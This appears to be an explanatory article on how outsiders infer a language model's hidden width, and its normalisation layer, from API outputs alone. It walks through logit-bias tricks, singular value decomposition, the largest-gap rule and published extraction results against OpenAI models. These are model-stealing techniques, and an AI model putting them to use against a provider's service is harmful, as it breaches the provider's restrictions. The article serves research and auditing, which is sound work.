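# Inferring the hidden width of a neural network from black-box output queries

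## What is a model's hidden width, and what can an outsider see?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and computes, for every word or word fragment on a fixed list, the probability that it comes next. The network passes its intermediate results from layer to layer as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden width, also called the hidden dimension or embedding size. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't disclose this number. Their customers use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive text back, sometimes with a few probabilities. This access is called "black-box" because the customer chooses the inputs and sees some of the outputs, but never sees the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network.

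Two research groups found in 2024 that a model's width can be worked out from its outputs alone. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) reports exact measurements for five OpenAI models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses a similar method to estimate the width of one OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, at about 4,096. Providers then restricted what their APIs return. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether the width can still be inferred from the remaining outputs, using openly published models. It recovers the width only approximately and with far more queries.

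### One prompt, step by step

Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights Meta has published, makes a convenient example because all its dimensions are public. Suppose a user sends it the words "The kettle is on the". A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. That list is the vocabulary, and Llama's has 128,256 entries. The model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in the prompt and passes these vectors through 32 layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to every vector, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the adjustment to what was there before. Two vectors must have the same length before anything can add them, so the length stays at 4,096 from the first layer to the last, and one number, the hidden width $h$, describes the whole stack. (Inside each layer there is also a step that works with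 a longer vector, of 14,336 numbers in this model. That is the feed-forward size, a separate quantity, although people sometimes use "hidden dimension" for it too.)

After the last layer, only the vector at the final token matters for the next word. Call it $x$. The model multiplies $x$ by the output projection matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and $h$ columns:

$$z = Wx$$

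Each entry of $z$ is a logit, the raw score of one token. To get the logit for "stove", the model multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in $x$ by the matching number in the "stove" row of $W$ and adds up the products. In Llama 3.1 8B, $W$ holds about 525 million weights, roughly a fifteenth of the model's total.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

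$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens, "stove", "table" and "moon", with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. APIs that report probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities, which here are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each is the logit minus 2.41, the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator. This amount is the same for every token but changes from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave every probability unchanged, so an outsider can calculate the differences between logits from the log-probabilities, but not their absolute level. This makes finding the width only slightly harder.

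The software running the model then draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. Many APIs let the user set a temperature, a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. At $T = 2$ the toy probabilities flatten to about 51, 31 and 19 percent. For one prompt that Ellis and colleagues examined, the 100 most likely tokens in a real vocabulary held 68 percent of the probability at temperature 1 and 14 percent at temperature 2.

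The hidden vector $x$ stays on the provider's servers. An outsider sees only outputs computed after $x$ is multiplied by $W$, a matrix with one dimension much larger than the other. Ellis and colleagues collected the sizes of the first four models below from the models' published configuration files. Carlini and colleagues give the sizes for the last, an early Llama model.

| Model | Hidden width | Vocabulary | Vocabulary ÷ width |
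|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 576 | 49,152 | 85 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2,048 | 50,304 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 31 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4,096 | 248,320 | 61 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 32,000 | 4 |

Most published language models have widths between about 1,000 and 8,000, and vocabularies between about 32,000 and 250,000. Even LLaMA 65B, which has a large width and a small vocabulary, produces about four logits for every number in its hidden vector. Newer models tend to have bigger vocabularies, which widens the gap. If a model computes 128,256 logits from a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, the logits can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions, and an outsider who collects enough lists of logits can count those directions.

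### Four levels of access

How easily anyone can do that depends on how much of $z$ the API reveals. Research in effect distinguishes four levels of access.

At the most generous level of access, the API returns all logits, which for a model like Llama 3.1 8B means 128,256 numbers per query. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that offered this. They analysed the case mainly because their other attacks first rebuild the logits and then proceed as if the API had supplied them. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers most likely withhold full logits because of cost. The amount of data supports this, since at four bytes per number the logits for a 500-word answer would take up about a quarter of a gigabyte. They add that providers may also want to prevent abuse, since full outputs are good material for training an imitation. Researchers can get all the logits from open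 models by running them themselves, and they test their methods on these models because they can look up the true width.

Until early 2024, the large providers usually offered top-k log-probabilities with logit bias. A top-k API returns log-probabilities for only the $k$ likeliest next tokens; OpenAI's returned five. Logit bias lets the user add a number to the logit of any chosen token before the softmax. OpenAI allowed biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens per query. Developers use logit bias to block an unwanted word, for example, or to keep an answer to a fixed format. A user can also use it to push a chosen token into the top $k$. In the toy example, a bias of 5 on "moon" raises its probability from 9 to 94 percent. The user knows the size of the bias and can subtract it afterwards, so repeating the process with other tokens eventually gives a value for every token in the vocabulary.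 Some APIs allow logit bias but return no log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues could still extract logits from an API of this kind, though they needed more queries.

A much more restrictive API returns only the log-probability of each generated token and offers no logit bias. If the model samples "stove", the user learns that its log-probability is −0.41, but learns nothing about "table" or "moon". The user can resend the prompt to try to get a different token, or raise the temperature so that unlikely tokens appear more often, but cannot request a particular token's score. Ellis and colleagues consider this the minimum access that modern APIs provide if they return any probabilities, and their whole attack requires nothing more.

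A user who sees only text, as in an ordinary chat window, gets no numbers but can still infer something about the model. Ellis and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Bojie Li that asks a model obscure factual questions and estimates its total number of weights from how many it answers correctly, on the reasoning that storing more facts takes more weights. This does not give the width, and none of the methods that Ellis and colleagues compare recovers the width from text alone.

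At all four levels, customers can measure the service's response time. Carlini and colleagues exclude timing by assuming that the API leaks nothing beyond its answers. Ellis and colleagues use timing to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, but they estimate width from the log-probabilities.

### Why developers withhold the width, and who wants it

Secrecy about architecture became explicit with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the standard design for language models, but gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI also committed to independent auditing and planned to share technical details with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.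 Google likewise withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model.

The competitive reason for secrecy is clearer for a whole model than for its width. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the fear that a rival will send a model many prompts, collect the answers and train a copy on them at a fraction of the original cost. It notes continuing allegations that some developers have done this. But such copying needs only questions and answers, so keeping the width secret does little to prevent it. The width does give a competitor a clue to the model's size, because the number of weights in each layer grows roughly with the square of the width. Models with more weights are more expensive to train and serve, so knowing the width helps a competitor guess at a rival's margins, but probably not much else. Finlayson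 and colleagues argue that a competitor who learned the width could neither recover the full output matrix from it nor use it to improve its own model.

Carlini and colleagues' general safety concern is that a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it. Their own attack recovers the width and, with more queries, the output projection matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates. They think this makes the model slightly less of a black box and might help later attacks, but they see no immediate practical consequence. Their stronger point is that outsiders had never before extracted precise information about the inside of a deployed transformer. OpenAI evidently thought the width worth protecting, because it asked them not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, which were still in service. It did let them publish the widths of three older models that had by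 then been retired.

Other people want the width for reasons that a provider may find harder to object to. A customer who pays for one model has no direct way to check that the provider still serves it. A service might also run somebody else's open model under its own name, in breach of a non-commercial licence. Finlayson and colleagues present their methods largely as tools for catching such things, and would prefer providers to leave the channel open. If the width changes, the provider has changed the model, but an unchanged width shows little, since Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, from three different developers, all have a width of 4,096. The same measurements contain a much finer fingerprint than the width. Ellis and colleagues, whose work the United States government funded in whole or in part, add forensic analysts who need to identify an unknown model behind an API. Outside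 researchers also want to know how large the leading models are and how they compare with one another.

Before 2024, outsiders mostly had to guess a model's size. In 2021, EleutherAI ran OpenAI's API models through standard benchmarks and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published for models of known size. The smallest, Ada, scored 43.4 percent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against 43.6 percent for a model with 350 million weights. The largest, Davinci, lined up with a model of 175 billion weights. EleutherAI called the evidence only "pretty suggestive". Price and speed offer another clue. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used them to estimate that GPT-4o has around 200 billion weights, but warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

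Attacks on the hardware could be more specific. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes how Wei and colleagues ran a spy program in 2020 on the same graphics processor as a network in training, and inferred the network's layers and settings from the delays as the chip switched between the two programs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) notes that such an attack is conceivable in public clouds, where several customers may share one chip. Someone with only an API key cannot set it up, however. Nor could they copy the model weight for weight, because the methods that do this for small networks do not scale to language models.

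## Why do a model's outputs reveal its hidden width?

The model computes its logits as $z = Wx$. Each of the $h$ numbers in the hidden vector $x$ multiplies one column of $W$, and the logits are the sum of these scaled columns. The columns are the same for every prompt, so the earlier layers can affect the logits only by setting the $h$ numbers in $x$.

### A model with two hidden numbers

A model small enough to work by hand shows the consequence. It has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its output projection matrix is

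$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logit of token 1 is the first hidden number, and the logit of token 2 is the second. The logit of token 3 is their sum, and the logit of token 4 is the first minus the second. If three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), the logits are (1, 2, 3, −1), (3, 1, 4, 2) and (2, −1, 1, 3).

An outsider sees only these three lists of four numbers. In each list, the third logit is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second. Only two of the four logits can therefore vary independently, and two is the hidden width. The third list also equals the second minus the first, entry by entry, because the hidden vectors are related in the same way and multiplying by $W$ preserves the relation. Any further prompt would also give a linear combination of the first two lists.

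Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, so its logits satisfy 128,256 − 4,096 = 124,160 independent linear constraints, too many to find by eye.

### The proof

Carlini and colleagues state the general fact as a short lemma. Send the model $n$ prompts and write the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$, with one row per token. Write the hidden vectors side by side in the same way as a matrix $H$, with $h$ rows and $n$ columns. Each column of $Q$ is $W$ times the matching column of $H$, so

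$$Q = WH$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Every column of $Q$ is a weighted sum of the $h$ columns of $W$, so at most $h$ columns of $Q$ can be linearly independent, and $\text{rank}(Q) \le h$. This half of the lemma holds for any prompts and any training, as long as the last step has the form $Wx$.

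The rank of $Q$ is exactly $h$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$. If $W$ has rank $h$, its columns are independent, so different hidden vectors always give different logits. Any linear relation among the columns of $Q$ must then also hold among the columns of $H$. $Q$ therefore has as many independent columns as $H$, which has $h$.

Both conditions normally hold. For the rank of $W$ to fall short in Llama 3.1 8B, one of its 4,096 columns would have to be an exact mixture of the others across all 128,256 rows, and nothing in training should cause this. The rank of $H$ would fall short if the hidden vectors for every prompt stayed inside a smaller space. Many models apply layer normalisation just before $W$, which removes one dimension by subtracting the average from the hidden vector so that its entries sum to zero. The layer then rescales the vector and adds a fixed learned vector, called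 a bias, which restores the lost dimension by moving the hidden vectors away from the origin. (Points on a flat sheet that misses the origin still need three dimensions to describe them as mixtures.) Carlini and colleagues found that the models they surveyed include this bias, so the rank of $H$ is still $h$.

If the second condition fails, the measured number is too low. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, showed this with a toy model whose hidden width was 64. Its hidden vectors combined eight underlying numbers with the output of a small nonlinear layer that could contribute 32 more directions. They filled 40 directions, and the analysis returned 40, with no sign of the other 24. The rank is therefore a lower bound on the width, because it counts only the directions the model uses. Unused directions would waste computation, so large shortfalls ought to be rare.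 Carlini and colleagues found one mild case, GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with a width of 768 that at ordinary precision behaves as if it had 757.

### Counting directions

Computers round their results, so in practice no column of $Q$ is an exact mixture of the others. The singular value decomposition gets around this by measuring how much of a matrix lies in each direction. It splits the matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

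$$Q = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

In each piece, $u$ is a pattern of scores across the tokens, $v$ lists how much of that pattern each prompt contains, and the singular value $\sigma$ is the size of the piece. The patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the lists. The decomposition orders the pieces from largest to smallest. *Singular Value Decompositions*, course notes from the University of Illinois, states that the rank equals the number of nonzero singular values.

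In the toy model, the two patterns are (3, 1, 4, 2) and (1, −3, −2, 4). The first prompt's logits are half the first pattern minus half the second, the second prompt's are the first pattern alone, and the third prompt's are half the first plus half the second. Each singular value here is the length of a pattern times the length of the list of its amounts in the three prompts. Both patterns have length √30. The first pattern's amounts are ½, 1 and ½, with length √1.5, so its singular value is √45, or about 6.71. The second pattern's amounts are −½, 0 and ½, with length √0.5, so its singular value is √15, or about 3.87. With three prompts there is also a third singular value, which is 0. Two singular values are non-zero, so the width is 2.

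Neither pattern is a column of $W$. The decomposition finds the plane that contains all the outputs but chooses its own axes within it, so it gives the number of directions but not $W$ itself. The singular values can drop sharply between used and unused directions. In a second toy model of width 64, this time with hidden vectors that filled all 64 directions, Khilar found that they fell by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th.

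### How many prompts and tokens it takes

The rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of rows or columns. If an outsider collects 1,000 outputs from a model of width 4,096, all 1,000 singular values will be clearly above zero, and the outsider learns only that the width is at least 1,000. With 4,096 outputs the count is right, but the outsider cannot yet rule out that another prompt would add a direction. The outsider knows the width only when extra prompts stop adding directions, as happened with the third prompt in the toy model.

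The same reasoning applies to tokens. Leaving a token out of the analysis deletes one row of $W$, and the rank stays at $h$ as long as the remaining rows still have rank $h$. Tokens 1, 2 and 3 would have been enough in the toy model, because the rule that binds the third logit to the first two shows that only two are free. With tokens 1 and 2 alone, a width of 2 would have looked the same as a width of 200. Carlini and colleagues note that any selection of more than $h$ tokens will do, unless the selected rows happen to have a smaller rank. For Llama 3.1 8B, 4,200 prompts and 4,200 tokens make a table of 17.6 million numbers, while the same prompts with the whole vocabulary would make 539 million. The smaller table is cheaper for an outsider who pays for each number.

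### Log-probabilities and the extra dimension

So far the outsider has had logits, but APIs that return scores at all return log-probabilities, with each prompt's constant subtracted. If $c$ is the list of constants, one per prompt, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the matrix of log-probabilities is

$$Y = WH - \mathbf{1}c^{\top}$$

The extra term adds one more pattern to the mixture, which shifts every token by the same amount, so the rank can rise to $h + 1$. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that adding a constant to each prompt's scores changes the rank by at most one.

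In the toy model, the constants are about 3.42, 4.44 and 3.42. The table shows how they change the singular values and how a simple correction reverses the change.

| | Logits | Log-probabilities | Centred log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 2, 3, −1 | −2.42, −1.42, −0.42, −4.42 | −0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25 |
| Prompt 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | −1.44, −3.44, −0.44, −2.44 | 0.5, −1.5, 1.5, −0.5 |
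| Prompt 3 | 2, −1, 1, 3 | −1.42, −4.42, −2.42, −0.42 | 0.75, −2.25, −0.25, 1.75 |
| Singular values | 6.71, 3.87, 0 | 7.70, 3.87, 0.99 | 3.87, 2.74, 0 |

The third list of log-probabilities is no longer the second minus the first, and the third singular value has risen from 0 to 0.99. Someone who counted the non-zero values would conclude that the width is 3. An error of one would hardly matter in a model with a width of 4,096, since developers usually choose round numbers, but it is easy to avoid.

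Finlayson and colleagues avoid it with the centred log-ratio transform, which subtracts from each log-probability the average over all $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\text{clr}(p)_i = \log p_i - \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \log p_j$$

Every log-probability for a given prompt contains the same constant. Their average contains it too, so subtracting the average cancels it and leaves each logit minus the average logit. In the table, the centred third list is again exactly the second minus the first.

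Centring the outputs is the same as subtracting the mean of each column of $W$ from that column, so the centred outputs still have rank at most $h$. They lose a dimension only if some linear combination of the columns of $W$ gives every token the same score. Moving the hidden state in that direction would shift all the logits equally, and the softmax would cancel the shift, so no method could detect it from probabilities.

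Finlayson and colleagues also give a deeper reason why the softmax loses nothing else. Two lists of probabilities can be "added" by multiplying them token by token and rescaling the result to sum to one. The softmax turns sums of logits into these "sums" of probabilities. In the toy model, the logits of prompts 1 and 3 add up to those of prompt 2, so multiplying the probabilities of prompts 1 and 3 and rescaling gives exactly the probabilities of prompt 2. The softmax therefore preserves the restriction to $h$ dimensions.

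The outsider can also remove the constant without the whole vocabulary, by subtracting either the average log-probability of any fixed selection of tokens or the log-probability of a single reference token. Both methods use up one token's worth of information, so the selection must include one more token than before. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used the reference-token version to reconstruct prompts that a user cannot see. It showed that the log-probabilities of $h + 1$ tokens normally contain everything in the hidden vector, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Its results were better with about $h + 100$ tokens chosen at random than with the first $h$ in the vocabulary, probably because some of those first tokens have nearly dependent rows in $W$. Random selection would also be sensible when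 measuring the width from a small number of tokens.

A temperature setting makes no difference to the argument, because it changes the singular values but not how many of them are zero.

### Where the idea came from

Yang and colleagues named the restriction the softmax bottleneck and saw it as a limit on what a language model can express, rather than as a threat to secrecy. They considered a table of the true log-probabilities of every possible next word in every possible context. They proved that if the table's rank exceeds the model's width by more than one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its other layers are.

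They suspected that the rank for real language is very high, because small changes in context change what can follow. After "north", for example, "korea" is likely in a news article on international politics but not in a textbook on American domestic history. They couldn't prove that the rank is high, since nobody has the true probabilities, but as evidence they showed that a model with a higher rank made better predictions. This model, a mixture of softmaxes, computes several probability distributions for each prompt and averages them. The bound no longer applies because the averaging comes after the exponentials in the softmax.

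To check that the new model had a higher rank, they took three models, stacked each one's log-probabilities on a standard test text into a matrix, and counted the singular values above rounding error. The vocabulary had 10,000 words. An ordinary softmax model of width 400 gave a rank of 400, and a variant of width 280 that mixed hidden vectors before a single softmax gave 280. (The possible extra dimension from the constants did not show up.) The mixture of softmaxes, also of width 280, gave 9,981. For the first two models, they had in effect measured the width from the outputs alone, though they already knew it. It was another six years before anyone did the same to a model whose width was secret.

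By then, developers had had years to remove the bottleneck but mostly hadn't. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) help explain why it does so little visible harm. They prove that, for any vocabulary size, a model with a hidden width of 2 can give the most likely next token its correct probability to any desired precision. If the rows of $W$ are equally spaced around a circle, for example, a hidden vector that points at one token's row gives that token the highest score, and lengthening the vector raises the token's probability smoothly from an equal share towards 1. The bottleneck restricts the probabilities of all the tokens taken together, which matters less if the model mostly needs to get the top token's probability right.

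Godey and Artzi found that the bottleneck slows training. The corrections that a model learns from have to pass backwards through $W$, and in the published models they examined, 95 to 99 percent of the correction signal, measured by its length as a vector, disappeared there. They also trained eight models with about two billion weights each, identical except that the output layer was squeezed to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The widest needed 700 million tokens to reach the accuracy that the narrowest reached after about 11 billion. This gives developers a reason to widen the bottleneck or replace the output layer, and either would change what an outsider can measure. But the fixes they tried without redesigning the output layer all made training slower.

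## How is the width read from measured outputs, and how accurately?

With exact arithmetic, an outsider could find the width by counting the non-zero singular values of a table of outputs. In practice, hardly any singular values are exactly zero, because language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic and rounding introduces small errors into the linear relations between the logits.

Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only about three decimal digits, as Ellis and colleagues note. Between 16 and 32 it can store only multiples of one eighth. In the toy model from the previous section, the third logit is always the sum of the first two. If the first two are 9.3125 and 8.375, the third should be 17.6875, but bfloat16 cannot represent that number, so the computer stores 17.75. Another prompt will produce a different error, so no other fixed rule fits the rounded outputs either. Over thousands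 of prompts, the errors spread into every available direction, so a table of 5,000 prompts has rank 5,000 whether the model's width is 768 or 4,096.

### What rounding does to the singular values

Small errors can change singular values only slightly, however. Write the measured table as $Q + E$, where $Q$ holds the exact logits and $E$ the errors. Weyl's inequality, a standard result in linear algebra, limits how far any singular value can move:

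$$|\sigma_i(Q+E) - \sigma_i(Q)| \le \|E\|_2$$

Here $\|E\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the error matrix. The model's $h$ singular values differ from their true values by at most $\|E\|_2$. The others would be zero without rounding, so they cannot exceed $\|E\|_2$. If the smallest of the model's singular values is several times larger than $\|E\|_2$, a visible drop separates them from the rest.

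Weyl's inequality allows the zero singular values to rise but does not guarantee that they will. Boutsikas, Drineas and Ipsen (2023), in *Small singular values can increase in lower precision*, found that converting a matrix from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers raised a singular value from about $10^{-16}$ to about $10^{-8}$, which is about the size of a 32-bit rounding error, while the large singular values hardly changed. They proved lower bounds on the rise for matrices whose large singular values are more than four times the size of the error.

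The toy model shows the same thing on a small scale. Its three prompts gave singular values of 6.71, 3.87 and 0. If an error changes one logit, the third one for prompt 3, from 1 to 1.01, the singular values become 6.71, 3.87 and 0.0033. The exact rank is now 3, but the third value is clearly too small to belong with the other two.

Rounding errors in the earlier layers change the hidden vector $x$, but $W$ maps any hidden vector to an output in the same $h$-dimensional space. Outputs leave that space only because of rounding in the multiplication by $W$ or afterwards, for example when the software computes log-probabilities.

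Collecting more data also makes the drop clearer. Rounding errors vary haphazardly from entry to entry and partly cancel, so the size of the error matrix grows roughly with the square root of the table's dimensions. The model's patterns repeat from prompt to prompt and add up. Doubling both the number of prompts and the number of tokens therefore roughly doubles the model's singular values, while the error grows by a factor of about 1.4. Experiments in *Stochastic Rounding Implicitly Regularizes Tall-and-Thin Matrices* (2024) are consistent with this. They included matrices with 10,000 rows and two identical columns, whose smallest singular value is exactly zero before rounding. After rounding, that value followed a lower bound that grows with the square root of the number of rows.

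### The largest-gap rule

The numerical rank is the number of singular values that stand clearly above rounding error. One way to find it is to choose a threshold and count the values above it, but an outsider doesn't know how large the provider's rounding errors are. Carlini and colleagues avoid the threshold by looking for the place where the singular values drop most sharply:

1. Choose a number $n$ larger than the width, and send the model $n$ random prompts.
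2. Record the full list of logits for each prompt, and stack the lists into a table $Q$.
3. Compute the singular values of $Q$ and sort them from largest to smallest: $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$.
4. Return the index $i$ for which $\log \lambda_i - \log \lambda_{i+1}$ is largest.

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the last step finds the point where one singular value exceeds the next by the largest factor. In the toy model with the rounding error, the first singular value is 1.7 times the second, and the second is about 1,160 times the third, so the rule returns 2, the correct width.

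Ratios work better than plain differences because real tables usually have a few very large singular values at the top. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that the output projection matrix of Meta's LLaMA 2 13B has one singular value far above the rest, in a direction that mostly reflects how common each token is. If a model's singular values were 10,000, 500, 400, 300 and 0.5, the largest difference would come after the first value, suggesting a width of 1, while the largest ratio would come after the fourth, suggesting a width of 4.

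The rule always returns some index, even if the data contain no real drop. Someone who collected too few prompts might get an answer of 1 simply because the top singular value is so large, so it makes sense to plot the spectrum as well. The rule also requires the outsider to choose $n$ larger than the width, which is unknown. Finlayson and colleagues solve this by adding outputs one at a time and stopping when the rank is 100 less than the number of outputs, which means that 100 outputs have added no new dimension.

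The experiments used about 1,000 more outputs than the width. The extra outputs help because the last few directions are hard to detect when the number of outputs only just reaches the width. If the hidden vectors had independent random entries with variance 1, the smallest singular value of a matrix of 4,096 of them, in a model of width 4,096, would be around 0.01, which rounding error could easily hide. With 5,096 vectors it would be about 7.

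Large errors are more harmful than rounding. If a bug returns a completely wrong list of scores for one prompt, that list adds a full-sized direction, and the rule counts it. Finlayson and colleagues point out that such faults can only raise the estimate. A hundred corrupted outputs would make a model of width 4,096 look like one of width 4,196, with an equally clean drop. The rule also works only if the spectrum has a drop. When an API reveals only the log-probabilities of sampled tokens, the spectrum slopes down smoothly, so Ellis and colleagues had to design a different detector.

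### Accuracy on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the rule on open models, using complete lists of logits. One of these, Pythia 1.4B, has a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every singular value was well above zero. Beyond 2,048 prompts, the number of significant singular values stopped growing. The largest drop between consecutive singular values came after the 2,047th, one short of the true width. The table gives the results for all six models they tested.

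| Model | Arithmetic | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32-bit | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 32-bit | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 16-bit | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16-bit | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 16-bit | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 16-bit | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Five of the six estimates are within one of the true width. Finlayson and colleagues tested smaller Pythia models, with widths from 512 to 1,024. They used single-token prompts, centred the log-probabilities and found that the singular values dropped exactly at the true width in every case.

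These 2024 tests showed that the method works when the outsider has complete and nearly exact outputs. They covered only three families of models, and outputs rebuilt through an API contain additional errors. But developers tend to choose round numbers for the width, so rounding each estimate in the table to the nearest multiple of 64 gives the right width for all six models, including GPT-2 Small.

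Providers often go below 16 bits to save more memory, by storing each weight in 8 or even 4 bits. This is called quantisation, and it might seem likely to blur the drop. Carlini and colleagues tested it on LLaMA 7B, comparing the usual 16-bit version with 8-bit and 4-bit versions at between 1,024 and 8,192 queries. All three versions gave the same width after the same number of queries. They found this unsurprising, because quantisation at these levels generally has little effect on a model's performance. The structure of the last layer suggests a stronger reason. Coarser weights turn $W$ into a slightly different matrix, but it still has $h$ columns, and its outputs still fill at most $h$ dimensions. As long as the software does the last multiplication at the same precision as before, quantising the weights adds no new directions. (Noise that a provider adds to the logits on purpose is different,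 because it comes after $W$.)

### GPT-2 Small and the directions a model uses

The estimate for GPT-2 Small was 11 too low, a much larger error than for the other models. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts through the model, which OpenAI has published, and computed the singular values of the final hidden vectors before the multiplication by $W$. At the model's default precision, only 757 directions appeared. (The paper describes this precision as 32-bit in its results and as 16-bit in its plot of the singular values.) In 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 appeared, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the rest. At the lower precision, the corresponding directions were apparently indistinguishable from rounding error.

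The method therefore measured GPT-2 Small's numerical rank of 757, which is the number of directions in which its outputs vary noticeably. The model's configuration file gives a nominal width of 768, which fixes the shape of its weight matrices and therefore its size and running cost. An outsider who took 757 as the nominal width would underestimate the number of weights per layer by only about 3 percent.

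An outsider can't ask a provider to rerun a model in 64-bit arithmetic, so the service's numerical precision limits how faint a direction the method can detect. Rounding to a conventional width corrects a small underestimate but not a large one, like that for Khilar's toy model, which used only 40 of its 64 directions.

Directions that barely affect the output may still matter inside the model. Cancedda studied the 5 percent of directions that $W$ amplifies least in the LLaMA 2 models (256 of 5,120 in the 13B version). Removing them from the output of one component in an early layer made the model's predictions much worse. The model uses these directions mainly for an attention sink. Each attention head gathers information from earlier tokens and must spread a fixed total of attention over them, so when it has nothing useful to gather, the spare attention goes to the first token. That token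 carries a very large vector pointing almost entirely in these directions, where it interferes little with the next prediction.

Carlini and colleagues cite this work as a similar observation to theirs, although Cancedda examined the singular values of $W$ and they examined those of the hidden vectors. Faint directions in LLaMA models don't seem to be faint enough to make the method underestimate the width, since it found the full width of both LLaMA models in the table. Neither experiment shows whether GPT-2 Small does anything useful with its 11 faint directions.

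### Identifying the normalisation layer

The same singular values can show which kind of normalisation layer a model applies just before $W$. Published language models almost all use one of two. RMSNorm divides the hidden vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives every vector the same length:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{h}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. LayerNorm subtracts the average before doing the same division. After either normalization, many models multiply each entry by a learned scale and add a learned bias (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*).

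LayerNorm's subtraction removes one dimension from the hidden vectors, and the bias restores it. An outsider can undo the effect of the bias by averaging the outputs over all prompts, token by token, and subtracting this average output from each one. The bias is the same for every prompt, so it cancels. The rank then falls to $h-1$ if the model uses LayerNorm. Under RMSNorm it stays at $h$, because the vectors spread over a whole sphere and no flat sheet contains them. (This averaging runs across prompts. The centring in the previous section averaged across tokens within one prompt, and an outsider who starts from log-probabilities needs both.)

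The toy model of width 2 shows the difference. For a vector of two unequal numbers, LayerNorm can produce only (1, −1) or (−1, 1), ignoring $\varepsilon$. With a bias of (1, 2), the hidden vector is always (2, 1) or (0, 3), and the logits are (2, 1, 3, 1) or (0, 3, 3, −3). These two lists are linearly independent, so the rank is 2. If half the prompts give each list, the average output is (1, 2, 3, −1). Subtracting the average from each list leaves (1, −1, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 0, −2), which are multiples of each other, so the rank falls to 1.

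This might explain why Pythia 1.4B was measured at 2,047. In a blog post about their paper, Carlini and colleagues attribute the missing dimension to the type of normalisation, and Pythia models do use LayerNorm. But they find in the paper that the bias restores the full rank, and Pythia 6.9B was measured at its full 4,096. Perhaps the bias in the smaller model adds only a weak last direction, so the largest drop comes just before it.

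The subtraction test worked without changes on models running in 32-bit arithmetic, but at lower precision Carlini and colleagues needed two adjustments. Subtracting the average output over all prompts worked better than subtracting the output for a single prompt, presumably because a single output's rounding errors enter every difference. They also computed the average in low precision before switching to 64-bit numbers for the singular values. With these changes, the $h$-th singular value dropped for the GPT-2 and Pythia models, which use LayerNorm, but not for the LLaMA models, which use RMSNorm.

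They then applied the test to log-probabilities from ada and babbage, two OpenAI models whose weights are secret. The last singular value dropped in both, which indicates LayerNorm. They expected this because GPT-3 inherited almost all of its architecture from GPT-2. They could not test the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted that data for security reasons.

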